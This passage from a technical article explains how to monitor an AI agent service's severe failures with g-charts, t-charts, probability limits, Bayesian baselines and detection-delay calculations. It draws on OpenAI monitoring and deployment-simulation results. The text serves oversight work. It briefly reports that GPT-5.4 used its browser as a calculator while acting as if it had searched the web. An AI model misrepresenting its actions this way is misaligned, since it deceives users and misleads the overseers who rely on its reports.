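| 7 | 69,988 | 38 | no signal | worsening |
| 8 | 77,640 | 7,652 | no signal | no signal |

With three-sigma limits, the operator would investigate the quiet three weeks before failure 5 and ignore two severe failures 38 tasks apart.

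Statistical software often draws the less useful version by default, so an operator should check. In the statistics package Minitab, the lower limit on a g-chart is always zero, according to its help page *Interpret the key results for a G Chart*. To catch worsening, Minitab adds a test for several zero gaps in a row, three in the page's example. That makes sense for a hospital counting whole days between infections. For a service counting tasks, a zero gap means the next task failed too, and three of those in a row have a probability of about one in a trillion.

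Other programs offer probability limits. SigmaXL's *Rare Events Prob G Chart* uses α = 0.00135, the probability that a value falls beyond a three-sigma limit on one side of a bell curve. This puts the upper limit much higher than on a regular g-chart, and SigmaXL suggests α = 0.01 if the limit is too high to be practical. The qcc package for R accepts either a number of standard deviations or a confidence level, according to R Documentation's *Statistics used in computing and drawing a Shewhart g chart*.

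### The t-chart

Probability limits for a t-chart come from the exponential distribution in the same way. With a mean gap of m, the lower limit is −m·ln(1 − α) and the upper limit is −m·ln(α). For the agent service, m is five days, and using α = 0.005 again gives limits of 36 minutes and 26.5 days. The *t_chart* function documented on docs.rs uses α = 0.00135, so it multiplies the mean gap by 0.00135 and 6.6077, which gives limits of about 10 minutes and 33 days.

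Many guides instead use Nelson's power transformation, which takes four steps.

1. Raise each gap y to the power 1/3.6, or about 0.2777, to get x = y^(1/3.6).
2. Calculate the mean of the transformed gaps, x̄, and the average *moving range*, which is the average difference between one transformed gap and the next, ignoring the sign.
3. Set the limits at x̄ ± 2.66 times the average moving range. The factor 2.66 converts the average moving range into three standard deviations.
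4. Raise the centre line and both limits to the power 3.6, which returns them to days, and plot them with the original gaps.

The power is 1/3.6 because an exponential variable raised to that power follows an almost symmetric Weibull distribution, as SigmaXL's *Control Chart Templates* notes.

ELFT's *T Chart Formula*, a worksheet from an English health trust, works through an example with 18 falls. The 17 gaps between them range from 1 to 15 days. The transformed gaps average 1.7, with an average moving range of 0.4, so the limits are 0.7 and 2.6, which convert back to 0.3 and 32.2 days. The worksheet drops any moving range above 3.27 times the average before setting the limits, so that one unusual event does not widen them. Because it records falls only by date, the shortest gap it can plot is one day, so no gap can be below the lower limit of 0.3 days.

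The baseline for the agent service is known, so the operator can calculate the limits from the Weibull distribution instead of from moving ranges. The transformed gaps have a mean of 1.409 and a standard deviation of 0.435, so the three-standard-deviation limits are 0.105 and 2.713. Raising these to the power 3.6 converts them back to gaps of about 26 seconds and 36 days.

The upper limit is reasonable. The lower limit is nearly useless because it is shorter than the 43 seconds between task starts, on average, so two consecutive tasks could both end in severe failures without a signal. The transformed gaps roughly follow a bell curve near the middle, but they can't go below zero, which is only about 3.2 standard deviations below their mean. The lower three-sigma line is therefore just above zero, and raising a number like 0.105 to the power 3.6 makes it far smaller.

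| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Stable gaps below the lower limit | Stable gaps above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma g-chart | none | 20 days | none | 1.8% |
| t-chart with Nelson's transformation | 26 seconds | 36 days | 0.006% | 0.07% |
| Probability limits, α = 0.00135 on each side | 10 minutes | 33 days | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Probability limits, α = 0.005 on each side | 36 minutes | 26.5 days | 0.5% | 0.5% |

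The table also helps explain the wide limits on the t-chart of births with oxygen deprivation in *SPC Charts for Rare Events*. That chart signals improvement only after 190 days without a case. The chapter calls these limits unnaturally wide and suggests that the data may not suit a t-chart. The method probably accounts for much of the width, because Nelson's upper limit is about 7.3 times the mean gap, whereas the three-sigma limit on the chapter's g-chart is about four times the mean.

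Putting three-sigma limits on the logarithms of the gaps instead gives false alarms unacceptably often, as McCool and Joyner-Motley found. For the agent service, the lower limit would be about 120 tasks, and 1.2% of gaps would fall below it even when the service was stable. McCool and Joyner-Motley also showed that with probability limits, the choice of transformation has no effect on how well the chart detects changes, because a gap of 38 tasks is below a limit of 50 whether the operator compares the numbers, their logarithms or their powers. The main reason to transform the gaps is then to use supplementary rules that assume normal data.

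### Zero gaps

Zero gaps cause problems on a t-chart. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a zero gap puts a point at the extreme bottom of the transformed scale and widens the moving ranges around it. An exact zero is also impossible under an exponential distribution, and some programs don't accept it. The docs.rs function returns no chart if any gap is zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for T Charts* (2025) describes a less obvious problem. The program gives zero gaps no weight when it estimates the distribution, so an operator's closest pairs of failures would not affect the estimate.

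Gaps of zero usually come from coarse timestamps. If the agent service recorded only the date of each failure, about 9% of its gaps would be zero, because the next failure would fall on the same day. The best fix is to record the time of the harmful action to the second. If only dates exist, the operator can draw a g-chart of the days between failures, where a gap of zero is valid. Exact exponential limits also work with an occasional zero if the baseline comes from earlier data, because the zero falls below the lower limit and correctly triggers a signal.

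### Tasks or time

For most agent services, counting tasks between failures is better than measuring time. A t-chart assumes that the number of opportunities for failure is about the same each day. SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure* gives the example of needle-stick injuries in a hospital, where days between injuries are a fair measure only if staff handle about as many needles each day. Growing or uneven traffic would distort a t-chart of an agent service's failures.

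Time is the natural choice when there are no tasks to count, for example with an agent that watches a server continuously, or when the log of completed tasks is unreliable. It is also easier to explain to managers. An operator can make a g-chart nearly as easy to explain by labelling its limits with the number of days those task counts usually take, as long as the chart still counts tasks.

### Reading the charts

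On a gap chart, higher points are better because they mean longer stretches without a severe failure. Low points mean failures close together. People used to charts of failure rates tend to read gap charts backwards, so the axis should have a clear label.

A linear vertical axis hides the region around the lower limit, which matters most. If the axis runs from 0 to 60,000 tasks, a lower limit of 50 is indistinguishable from the bottom edge. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 10 to 100 as much space as the range from 10,000 to 100,000, so an operator can see whether a point lies above or below the limit. Zero has no logarithm, which is a good reason to include the failing task in the gap so that every gap is at least 1.

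Points are equally spaced along the horizontal axis regardless of how much time passed between them, so three failures in one afternoon take up as much width as three failures over two months. Writing the date under each point helps readers avoid mistaking the spacing for elapsed time.

The centre line can be the mean gap or the median. ELFT's g-chart worksheet estimates the median by multiplying the mean by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The median is the right choice for run rules, such as the common one that signals when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. In a stable service, any given eight gaps have a 1 in 256 chance of all falling below the median, and the same chance of all falling above it. But 63% of the gaps are shorter than the mean, so the chance of all eight falling below the mean is about 1 in 39, and above it about 1 in 3,000. With the mean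 as the centre line, the rule would often signal worsening in a stable service and rarely detect a real improvement.

An operator shouldn't wait for the next failure before looking for improvement. Once 52,980 tasks have passed since the last severe failure, the current gap has already reached the upper limit. One practitioner, commenting under an article by the statistician Donald Wheeler, plots a "ghost point" where the next point would land if a failure happened now. The operator can also calculate (1 − p0)^n, the probability of going n tasks without a severe failure if the failure rate is still p0.

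An unfinished gap can't signal worsening, because a short one only means that a failure happened recently, and the next may be weeks away. A long gap that signals improvement may instead mean that the monitor has stopped working, so the first response should be to check that it still catches planted failures.

### Charting rates instead of gaps

Wheeler recommends a different chart, which doesn't assume a geometric or exponential distribution. The operator converts each gap into a rate and plots the rates on an *individuals chart*, an ordinary control chart with limits at the mean plus or minus 2.66 times the average moving range. Short gaps become high rates, so an increase in errors appears as a point above the upper limit, where the chart has room to show it.

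Wheeler's *Charts for Rare Events* describes a department that had eight spills in 55 months. A chart of monthly counts shows nothing unusual, but the gaps between spills shrink from 322 days to 115, which means the rate rises from 1.13 to 3.17 spills a year. The seven rates average 1.77, with an average moving range of 0.42, which gives an upper limit of 2.89. The last rate is above that limit, so it signals an increase.

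The example is less convincing on a closer look because the last gap, 115 days, is not unusual by itself. The mean gap is about 229 days, and if spills happened at random at a constant rate, about 39% of gaps would be 115 days or shorter. The better evidence is that almost every gap is shorter than the one before it, which would rarely happen with random spills. Wheeler's chart signals because the earlier rates are so similar that the limits are narrow.

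Random failures produce much more erratic rates. With the agent service's geometric gaps, the average of the individual rates is p0·ln(1/p0)/(1 − p0), or about 9.2 failures per 10,000 tasks, against a true rate of 1. A few very short gaps account for most of the excess. They also inflate the moving ranges and therefore the limits.

In the invented history above, the gap of 38 tasks is a rate of 263 failures per 10,000 tasks, while the other six rates are all below 4. The seven rates have a mean of 39 and an average moving range of 88, so the upper limit is 275. The 38-task gap raises the limit so much that its own rate falls below it, and the chart doesn't signal.

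For such extremes, Wheeler recommends using the median rate and the median moving range, which a single short gap hardly affects. For the same seven gaps, this lowers the upper limit to about 12 failures per 10,000 tasks. The gap of 38 tasks now counts as a signal, but so would any gap shorter than about 820 tasks. Even in a stable service, one gap in 13 is that short.

Woodall, Mao and Ginther (2017) found the same two problems when they tested Wheeler's method by simulation. They used charts of the gaps to detect improvement and charts of the reciprocals to detect deterioration. Limits based on the mean were often ineffective. Limits based on the median avoided that problem but gave an unacceptably high proportion of false alarms.

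If gaps are exponentially distributed and the limits are calculated from medians over a long baseline, about 6% of a stable process's points would exceed the upper limit on the chart of gaps, and about 14% would exceed the upper limit on the chart of rates. Nearly one point in five would be a false alarm on one chart or the other.

A reader of Wheeler's *Working with Rare Events* (2011) got a similar figure for the article's example of infection rates. The reader found that the data fitted a geometric distribution and calculated that 18.3% of random points from it would fall outside Wheeler's limits. Wheeler had marked 20% of the points as signals. Wheeler replied that a control chart is used to find out whether a process is stable enough for any probability model to apply, so starting with a model assumes the answer.

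Wheeler has a point, because limits from a geometric distribution are only as good as the assumption of a constant failure rate. But limits that ignore the distribution still have some false alarm rate when failures occur at random, whether or not anyone calculates it, and a rate of one in five would leave an operator investigating changes that never happened.

SPC for Excel's *The g Chart vs the Individuals Chart* (2021) compares the two charts on the time between hospital infections before and after new procedures. Fourteen gaps before the change averaged 13.9 days, and the eleven gaps after it ranged from 41 to 87 days. All eleven exceeded the upper limit on an individuals chart, but none did on a g-chart with probability limits, although they formed a long run above its centre line. The article concludes that the individuals chart is the simplest option and, at least for these data, the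 best.

The early gaps in this example are unusually regular. Their standard deviation is about 7 days, around half their mean, whereas the two would be nearly equal if infections occurred at random. Random gaps with the same mean would exceed the individuals chart's upper limit of about 36 days one time in 14, even with no improvement. The individuals chart responds faster partly because its limit is much lower, and a g-chart with a larger α on the upper side would also respond faster. If an agent service's failures arrive at random, the operator can choose the false alarm rate by using a g-chart with probability limits.

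## Setting the baseline from few failures or none

Probability limits depend on the baseline rate. So far we have assumed that the agent service's rate is known to be one severe failure in 10,000 tasks, but *Bayesian Monitoring of Times Between Events* (2017) points out that the rate is rarely known in practice. An operator has to estimate it from a handful of failures, and the agent may change before the estimate improves much.

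### Learning the rate, then monitoring it

*Adjustment of Control Limits for Geometric Charts* (Kim and Lee, 2015) describes two phases of charting. In Phase I, the operator collects data from a stable process, estimates its failure rate and calculates the limits. In Phase II, the operator compares each new gap with those limits, which have to stay fixed. If the operator recalculated them after every failure, a slowly worsening agent would raise its own baseline failure rate, and its gaps would keep looking normal.

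Phase I data should come only from the stable process. Suppose the service has ten severe failures in its first 100,000 tasks, but four of them happened in a stretch of 5,000 tasks when a faulty update gave the agent write access to a database. Leaving out that stretch gives six failures in 95,000 tasks, or 0.63 per 10,000 instead of 1. The operator has to remove all the tasks in the stretch, not just the failures, and only if someone has found the cause. Removing failures just because they came close together would make the baseline rate too low.

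### How uncertain a rate from a few failures is

Suppose there was no faulty update, and the service had ten failures in 100,000 tasks over 50 days. The estimated rate is one failure per 10,000 tasks, but a service with a different true rate could easily have produced the same count. The usual 95% interval runs from the rate at which ten or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here that is 0.48 to 1.84 failures per 10,000 tasks, so the true rate could be about half the estimate or nearly twice it.

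The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Failures in the baseline | Time to collect them | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 days | 0.21 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 50 days | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 5 months | 0.67 to 1.4 |
| 100 | 16 months | 0.81 to 1.2 |
| 400 | 5.5 years | 0.90 to 1.1 |

An error in the baseline affects the rate of false alarms at the lower limit in two ways. If p is the true failure rate, a gap falls below the limit L with probability of about Lp, and gaps end at a rate of p per task. False alarms of worsening therefore occur at a rate of about Lp² per task. If the true rate is 1.84 times the estimate, false alarms occur 3.4 times as often as the operator intended.

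The upper limit is even more sensitive to error in the estimated rate. If the true rate is p and the estimate is p̂, a gap from a stable process exceeds the limit with probability α^(p/p̂), so the estimation error affects the exponent. The table shows the effect for an operator who estimates one failure in 10,000 tasks and uses α = 0.005 on each side, which gives limits of 50 and 52,980 tasks.

| True failures per 10,000 tasks | Time between false signals of worsening | Time between false signals of improvement |
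|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 12 years | 4 months |
| 1.00 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.84 | 10 months | 127 years |

The top row is the dangerous case because the operator had bad luck during Phase I and overestimated the failure rate. If failures then double, the rate rises to 0.96 per 10,000, almost exactly the chart's baseline.

### How much data the research calls for

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2002) found in *On the Performance of Geometric Chart with Estimated Control Limits* that estimating the control limits can significantly distort the false alarm probability even with 10,000 items in Phase I, although the average run length usually changes only mildly. For the agent service, 10,000 tasks would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time.

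Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2013), in *Geometric Charts with Estimated Control Limits*, looked at how much the run length varies from one operator to the next. They argued that this variation, not the average, is the right thing to check, because each operator has one Phase I sample and has to use the limits it produces. They concluded that Phase I samples have to be larger than Yang and colleagues had suggested.

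Hong and Lee (2015), in *Comparisons of the Performance with Bayes Estimator and MLE for Control Charts*, calculated this variation for the same baseline rate as the agent service. They designed the chart to give a false alarm every 370 points on average. With a baseline of 100,000 tasks, operators averaged 326 points between false alarms, with a standard deviation of 154 across operators. With a million tasks, or 500 days of work, the average was 368 and the standard deviation was still 88. Even with five million tasks, nearly seven years of work, the standard deviation was 45.

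Time-based charts have the same problem. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (Negi, 2025) simulated charts for gaps that follow a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise, fall or stay constant as time passes since the last failure. When the rate was constant (the exponential distribution), charts based on 30 gaps were designed to average 370 points between false alarms, but the actual average ranged from 102 to 513 for the middle 90% of operators. The spread became small only at around 5,000 gaps, which the agent service would take 68 years to collect. The study assumes that the operator already knows the shape of the distribution, so a real chart would do worse.

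Albers's *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes* sets an easier standard. It considers only the lower limit and accepts a one in five chance that the run length between false alarms is more than 20% shorter than intended. Under this standard, a chart that plots a point after every r failures needs about 11.3r² baseline failures. An ordinary g-chart has r = 1, so 12 failures are enough, or two months of work. A chart with r = 5 needs 284, or almost four years.

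With fewer failures, Albers multiplies the lower limit by 1 − c, where c is roughly 0.84/√m − 0.25 for a g-chart with m baseline failures. Five failures give c = 0.13, which lowers the limit from 50 tasks to 44. With ten failures the correction is under 2%. Kim and Lee instead widen both limits by an amount that depends on the sample size and the number of failures. This brings the average run length close to its target for moderate samples but overshoots for small ones. With 40,000 tasks at one failure in 10,000, the average run length rises from 278 points to 439, against a target of 370, and the standard deviation rises from 169 to 256.

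These corrections are all meant to prevent false alarms. An operator who worries more about missing a dangerous change can instead calculate the lower limit from the low end of the interval. With a low end of 0.48 failures per 10,000 tasks, the limit becomes 104 tasks instead of 50. If the true rate is 1 per 10,000, false alarms of worsening then come about every 16 months instead of every 32. This seems worthwhile for severe failures, since investigating two failures that happened an hour apart takes little effort.

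### A record with no failures

If Phase I contains no failures, the estimated rate is zero and the limits are undefined. The data still rule out high rates. At a failure rate of p, the probability of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. If a new agent completes 10,000 tasks without a severe failure, its rate could still be three in 10,000, three times the baseline of the existing service. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised no flags for GPT-6 Astra at level 4, the most severe level. By the rule of three, such flags could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

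Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks takes 30,000 tasks without a failure, or 15 days at 2,000 tasks a day. An agent that fails at exactly that rate has only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. An agent with half that rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the record still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks.

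The rule works only if the operator starts the count at a point chosen for reasons unrelated to when failures occurred, such as the launch of a new model, and includes every failure since. An operator who starts at the last severe failure and counts 30,000 tasks without another can't conclude that the rate is now at most one in 10,000. At the baseline rate, one gap in twenty is that long, so a stable service will eventually produce one.

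The bound also covers only failures that the monitor can catch. If the monitor catches a share c of all failures, the bound on the true rate is 3/(cn). For example, if it catches 40% of failures and detects none in 10,000 tasks, the bound is 7.5 failures per 10,000 tasks.

### Starting a chart before the first failure

An operator who launches a new agent usually has some idea of its failure rate, perhaps from a previous model or a similar service. A Bayesian estimate combines this idea with the data as they arrive. The operator expresses the initial belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible rates. A gamma distribution is convenient because its two parameters, a and b, work like a failures already seen in b tasks. Its density is proportional to

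p^(a−1) · e^(−bp),

and its mean is a/b. The probability of N failures in m tasks is proportional to p^N · e^(−mp) when failures are rare. Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + N and b + m. The updated estimate is therefore

(a + N)/(b + m).

On the first day, the operator can use a prior of one failure in 10,000 tasks to set limits of 50 and 52,980 tasks between failures. The operator can also plot the wait from launch to the first failure as a gap, because the chance of failure on the next task doesn't depend on how long ago the last failure was.

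The table shows how three priors respond to the first 20,000 tasks, in estimated failures per 10,000 tasks.

| Prior | Before any tasks | After no failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior, data only | undefined | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 failure in 10,000 tasks | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 failure in 5,000 tasks | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 10 failures in 100,000 tasks | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The estimates from the two priors equivalent to one failure start a factor of two apart but soon converge. The estimate from the prior equivalent to ten failures barely changes, even though five failures in 20,000 tasks is 2.5 times the number expected under that prior. A prior this strong is justified only if the operator has evidence equivalent to ten failures of this particular agent, and ten failures of a different model are weaker evidence.

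With a = 1 and no failures, the 95% upper bound is 3/(b + m), which is the rule of three with the prior's b imaginary tasks added to the m real ones. An overconfident prior, one with b too large, therefore makes the bound too low.

Hong and Lee tested the same approach with a beta distribution, which is nearly identical at these rates. They used weak priors, equivalent to one or two failures, and a baseline of 100,000 tasks. When the prior's mean was half the true rate, the average run length was at least the target of 370 points. When the mean was twice the true rate, it was around 300, worse than with no prior. Optimistic priors also make deterioration easier to detect, because they raise the lower limit. The choice of prior hardly mattered after five million tasks, but an agent service will need a prior long before then.

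### Failure types that testing has not revealed

The rule of three and the Bayesian estimate both apply to a failure that the operator has already defined, but an agent may also fail in a way nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will contain a type of failure that has not yet appeared in testing.

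The method works like a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the probability of a new failure type in a session is below some value u. A session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. A session with a new type multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the true probability is u or higher, the game is not in the gambler's favour, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the money reaches $20, the developer can rule out u at the 95% level.

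With the largest bet and no new types, the gambler has (1 + u)^n dollars after n sessions, which reaches $20 at about n = 3/u, as in the rule of three. The full method takes somewhat more sessions because it spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, but it lets developers check the bound after every session and stop whenever it is low enough.

Li and colleagues tried this on 5,001 coding sessions from SWE-chat, in which a language model had found 538 types of failure. The probability that the next session would show a new type fell from about 15% to below 10% over 3,000 sessions, and certifying that it was under 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. In a version where a language model did most of the labelling, the testers needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

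These figures are far from one in 10,000, which would take at least 30,000 sessions with no new failure type. The method also treats all failure types alike, so a new way to delete a database counts the same as a new way to misname a file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle failures that are very unlikely but very damaging. It is more useful for deciding when to stop testing than for setting a baseline, but any severe failure type found during testing should be added to the monitor's instructions before the chart starts.

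### Estimating the rate before release

Deployment Simulation, the replay method behind OpenAI's Codex figures, can also give an operator a baseline before a new model handles any live tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Developers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. The share of these responses that graders mark as bad is the forecast. After release, the developers apply the same graders to live conversations to check the forecast.

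OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its pre-release forecasts of behaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. An estimate from three observed failures has about the same error, and the agent service would take 15 days to collect them. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a rate of one in 10,000 is within its range.

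Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulated and live environments.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools affect the outside world, and it isn't safe to test on live systems whether an unreleased model would delete files. For coding agents, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gives that model access to a copy of the code as it was at the time. In a test on OpenAI staff's own coding tasks, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

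Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its own staff using the model and found more level 3 actions than with GPT-5.5. When the staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

OpenAI compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so that errors in the simulation largely cancel. An operator can do the same and multiply the ratio by the old model's observed rate to get a baseline for the new one. Suppose the agent service replays 100,000 stored tasks, and the old model fails on 8 and the new one on 16. The ratio is 2, so if the old model's observed rate is one in 10,000, the new model's baseline is two in 10,000. But with so few failures, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.4. OpenAI's 73 flags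 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra give a ratio of 2.1 with a narrower interval, about 1.4 to 3.2.

Simulation saves time, but setting a baseline still requires observing some failures. Replaying each task several times would produce more failures, although repeats of the same risky task are not independent evidence.

### When the agent changes

A new model, prompt or tool can change the failure rate, and the old baseline may then no longer apply. In 2026 these changes came about as fast as a baseline could be learned. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT by March, followed it with GPT-5.5, and published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a rate of about one new model every 60 days. The agent service has about 12 severe failures in 60 days. An operator who restarted the baseline with every model and used 50 days for Phase I would have ten days left to use the chart. Collecting Benneyan's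 minimum of 25 points would take 125 days, and two more models would have come out by then. Changes to prompts and tools between releases leave even less time to use the chart.

Restarting the chart can also hide an increase in failures. If the new model fails twice as often as the old one and the operator sets a new baseline from it, the doubled rate becomes normal and the chart never signals. An operator who wants to know whether the new model is more dangerous should keep the old limits.

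Using a target instead of an estimate also avoids restarting. Albers notes that the baseline is known when an outside quality requirement prescribes it. If the operator decides that customers can tolerate one severe failure in 10,000 tasks, that figure has no estimation error and applies to every model. The chart then shows whether the agent fails more often than the tolerated rate, but it may not detect a very safe agent getting worse while staying within that rate.

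Evidence from ChatGPT suggests that the old rate is often a good guess for a new model. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a prediction of no change. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came between models. These were mostly chatbot behaviours, and the level 3 results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show that severe agent failures can shift considerably from one release to the next. An operator can start from the old rate, but should run a simulation where possible to look for a large change.

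The table gives a reasonable response to each kind of change.

| Change | What to do with the limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the prompt | Keep them | The effect is probably too small to measure |
| New model, same tasks and monitor | Keep them and mark the date on the chart | A rise in failures is what the operator wants to see |
| New monitor or severity rule | Regrade old transcripts and recalculate, or restart if that is impossible | Old and new points are not comparable |
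| New tool that makes a new kind of harm possible | Start a separate chart for tasks that can use it | The old rate contains no information about the new harm |
| Confirmed improvement | Restart at the lower rate | The old limits would let failures climb back unnoticed |
| Confirmed worsening | Keep them until someone fixes the cause | A restart would make the worse rate the new normal |

When a restart is necessary, the operator can keep the old record as a prior with reduced weight. For example, ten failures in 100,000 tasks under the old model might count as two in 20,000. If the new model then has five failures in its first 20,000 tasks, the estimate becomes seven in 40,000, or 1.75 per 10,000. With the old record at full weight, the estimate would be 1.25 per 10,000. The one-fifth weight is a judgement about how similar the two models are, and simulation results can inform it.

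Monitoring is also possible without a baseline. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, use Fisher's exact test to compare the failures before and after every point at which the rate might have changed. If the strongest of these comparisons passes a threshold, the chart signals a change, discards the earlier data and starts again.

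The thresholds are the weakness, because Ross and colleagues calculated them for a process that fails half the time. A chart designed to average 500 observations between false alarms did so at a failure rate of 50%, but averaged around 1,000 at a rate of 1%, so it was slower to signal than intended. The lowest rate they tested was 1%. If one task in 10,000 fails, a run of 500 tasks would usually contain no failures, so an operator would need new thresholds based on much longer simulations.

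## How long a g-chart takes to notice that failures have become more frequent

Even with an accurate baseline, a g-chart can take most of a year to signal that an agent's severe failures have become twice as frequent. An operator can calculate the delay in advance from the baseline rate and the lower limit.

### From failures to tasks and days

A gap chart's average run length is counted in failures rather than time, so it is a misleading measure of delay. In an example from Albers, a chart with a lower limit at α = 0.005 averages 200 failures between false alarms, and 100 failures to a signal after the failure rate doubles. Because failures also arrive twice as often, the average time to a signal is a quarter of the earlier time between false alarms. Zwetsloot, Mahmood and Woodall (2019), in *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, advise judging such charts by time to signal.

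Suppose a chart signals whenever a gap is n tasks or fewer, and the failure rate has risen from p0 to θp0. The chance that any one failure triggers a signal is the chance that it ends a gap of at most n tasks:

1 − (1 − θp0)^n.

The average number of failures up to and including the signal is the reciprocal:

1/[1 − (1 − θp0)^n].

Each gap now averages 1/(θp0) tasks, so the average number of tasks to a signal is

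1/(θp0 · [1 − (1 − θp0)^n]).

For small α, the limit n is about α/p0, and the chance of a signal at each failure is about nθp0, or θα. A signal therefore takes about 1/(θα) failures and

1/(θ² · α · p0) tasks.

The number of tasks before a signal falls with the square of the shift factor θ. One factor of θ comes from failures arriving sooner, and the other from each failure being more likely to trigger a signal.

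For the agent service, α = 0.005 gives a limit of 50 tasks. The table uses the exact formula and adds two services with the same failure rate but different workloads.

| Failure rate compared with baseline | Failures to signal | Tasks to signal | At 200 tasks a day | At 2,000 tasks a day | At 200,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (false alarm) | 200 | 2,005,000 | 27 years | 2.7 years | 10 days |
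| 1.5 times | 134 | 892,000 | 12 years | 15 months | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 100 | 502,000 | 6.9 years | 251 days | 2.5 days |
| 5 times | 40 | 81,000 | 13 months | 40 days | 10 hours |
| 10 times | 20 | 20,500 | 102 days | 10 days | 2.5 hours |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 253 | 30 hours | 3 hours | 2 minutes |

If an update makes severe failures a hundred times as frequent, the g-chart signals within hours, after two or three failures. If the update only doubles their frequency, the chart takes about eight months to signal. The agent service has about 100 severe failures in that time, about 50 more than it would have had without the update.

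Subtracting the failures that would have happened anyway leaves about (θ − 1)/(θ²α) extra failures before the signal. This number is largest at θ = 2, so a doubling of the failure rate causes more extra failures before the signal than any other increase. Tripling causes about 45 and a tenfold rise about 18.

These averages assume that the rate changes immediately after a failure. Zwetsloot, Mahmood and Woodall call this the zero-state case and consider a change at a random moment much more realistic. The first failure after a change at a random moment usually ends a gap that began long before the change. That gap is rarely short enough to trigger a signal, so the operator has to wait for about one more failure. If the rate doubles, this adds two and a half days to the average wait of 251 days. If the rate rises a hundredfold, the average wait increases from 3 hours to about 4.

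### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

An operator can speed up the chart by raising the lower limit, at the price of more false alarms.

| α | Lower limit (tasks) | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling | Failures before that signal | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 13.7 years | 3.4 years | 500 | 50 days |
| 0.005 | 50 | 2.7 years | 251 days | 100 | 10 days |
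| 0.01 | 100 | 16 months | 126 days | 50 | 5 days |
| 0.05 | 512 | 100 days | 26 days | 10 | 30 hours |
| 0.1 | 1,053 | 50 days | 13 days | 5 | 18 hours |

In every row, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about a quarter of the time between false alarms. This follows from the square rule, since θ = 2 gives θ² = 4. Changing α lengthens or shortens both times together, so it cannot improve their ratio.

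The simplest way to choose α is to decide how often a false alarm is acceptable. *A Real Time Monitoring Approach for Bivariate Event Data* (Zwetsloot, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) sets α equal to the mean gap divided by the desired average time between false alarms. The agent service has a mean gap of five days, so an operator who can tolerate one false alarm a year would use α = 5/365, or about 0.014. The limit is then 137 tasks, and the chart takes about three months to detect a doubling of the failure rate.

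False alarms about severe failures take little effort to investigate, so a limit near 500 tasks, with three or four false alarms a year, seems more sensible for the agent service than a limit based on the customary small values of α.

### Comparison with a p-chart

A weekly p-chart for the agent service gives a false alarm about once every 16 months. A g-chart with a limit of 103 tasks has the same false alarm rate, so the two can be compared fairly.

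| Failure rate compared with baseline | Weekly p-chart | g-chart with a limit of 103 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (false alarm) | 16 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 46 days | 123 days |
| 5 times | 8.5 days | 20 days |
| 10 times | 7 days | 5 days |
| 100 times | 7 days | 2 hours |

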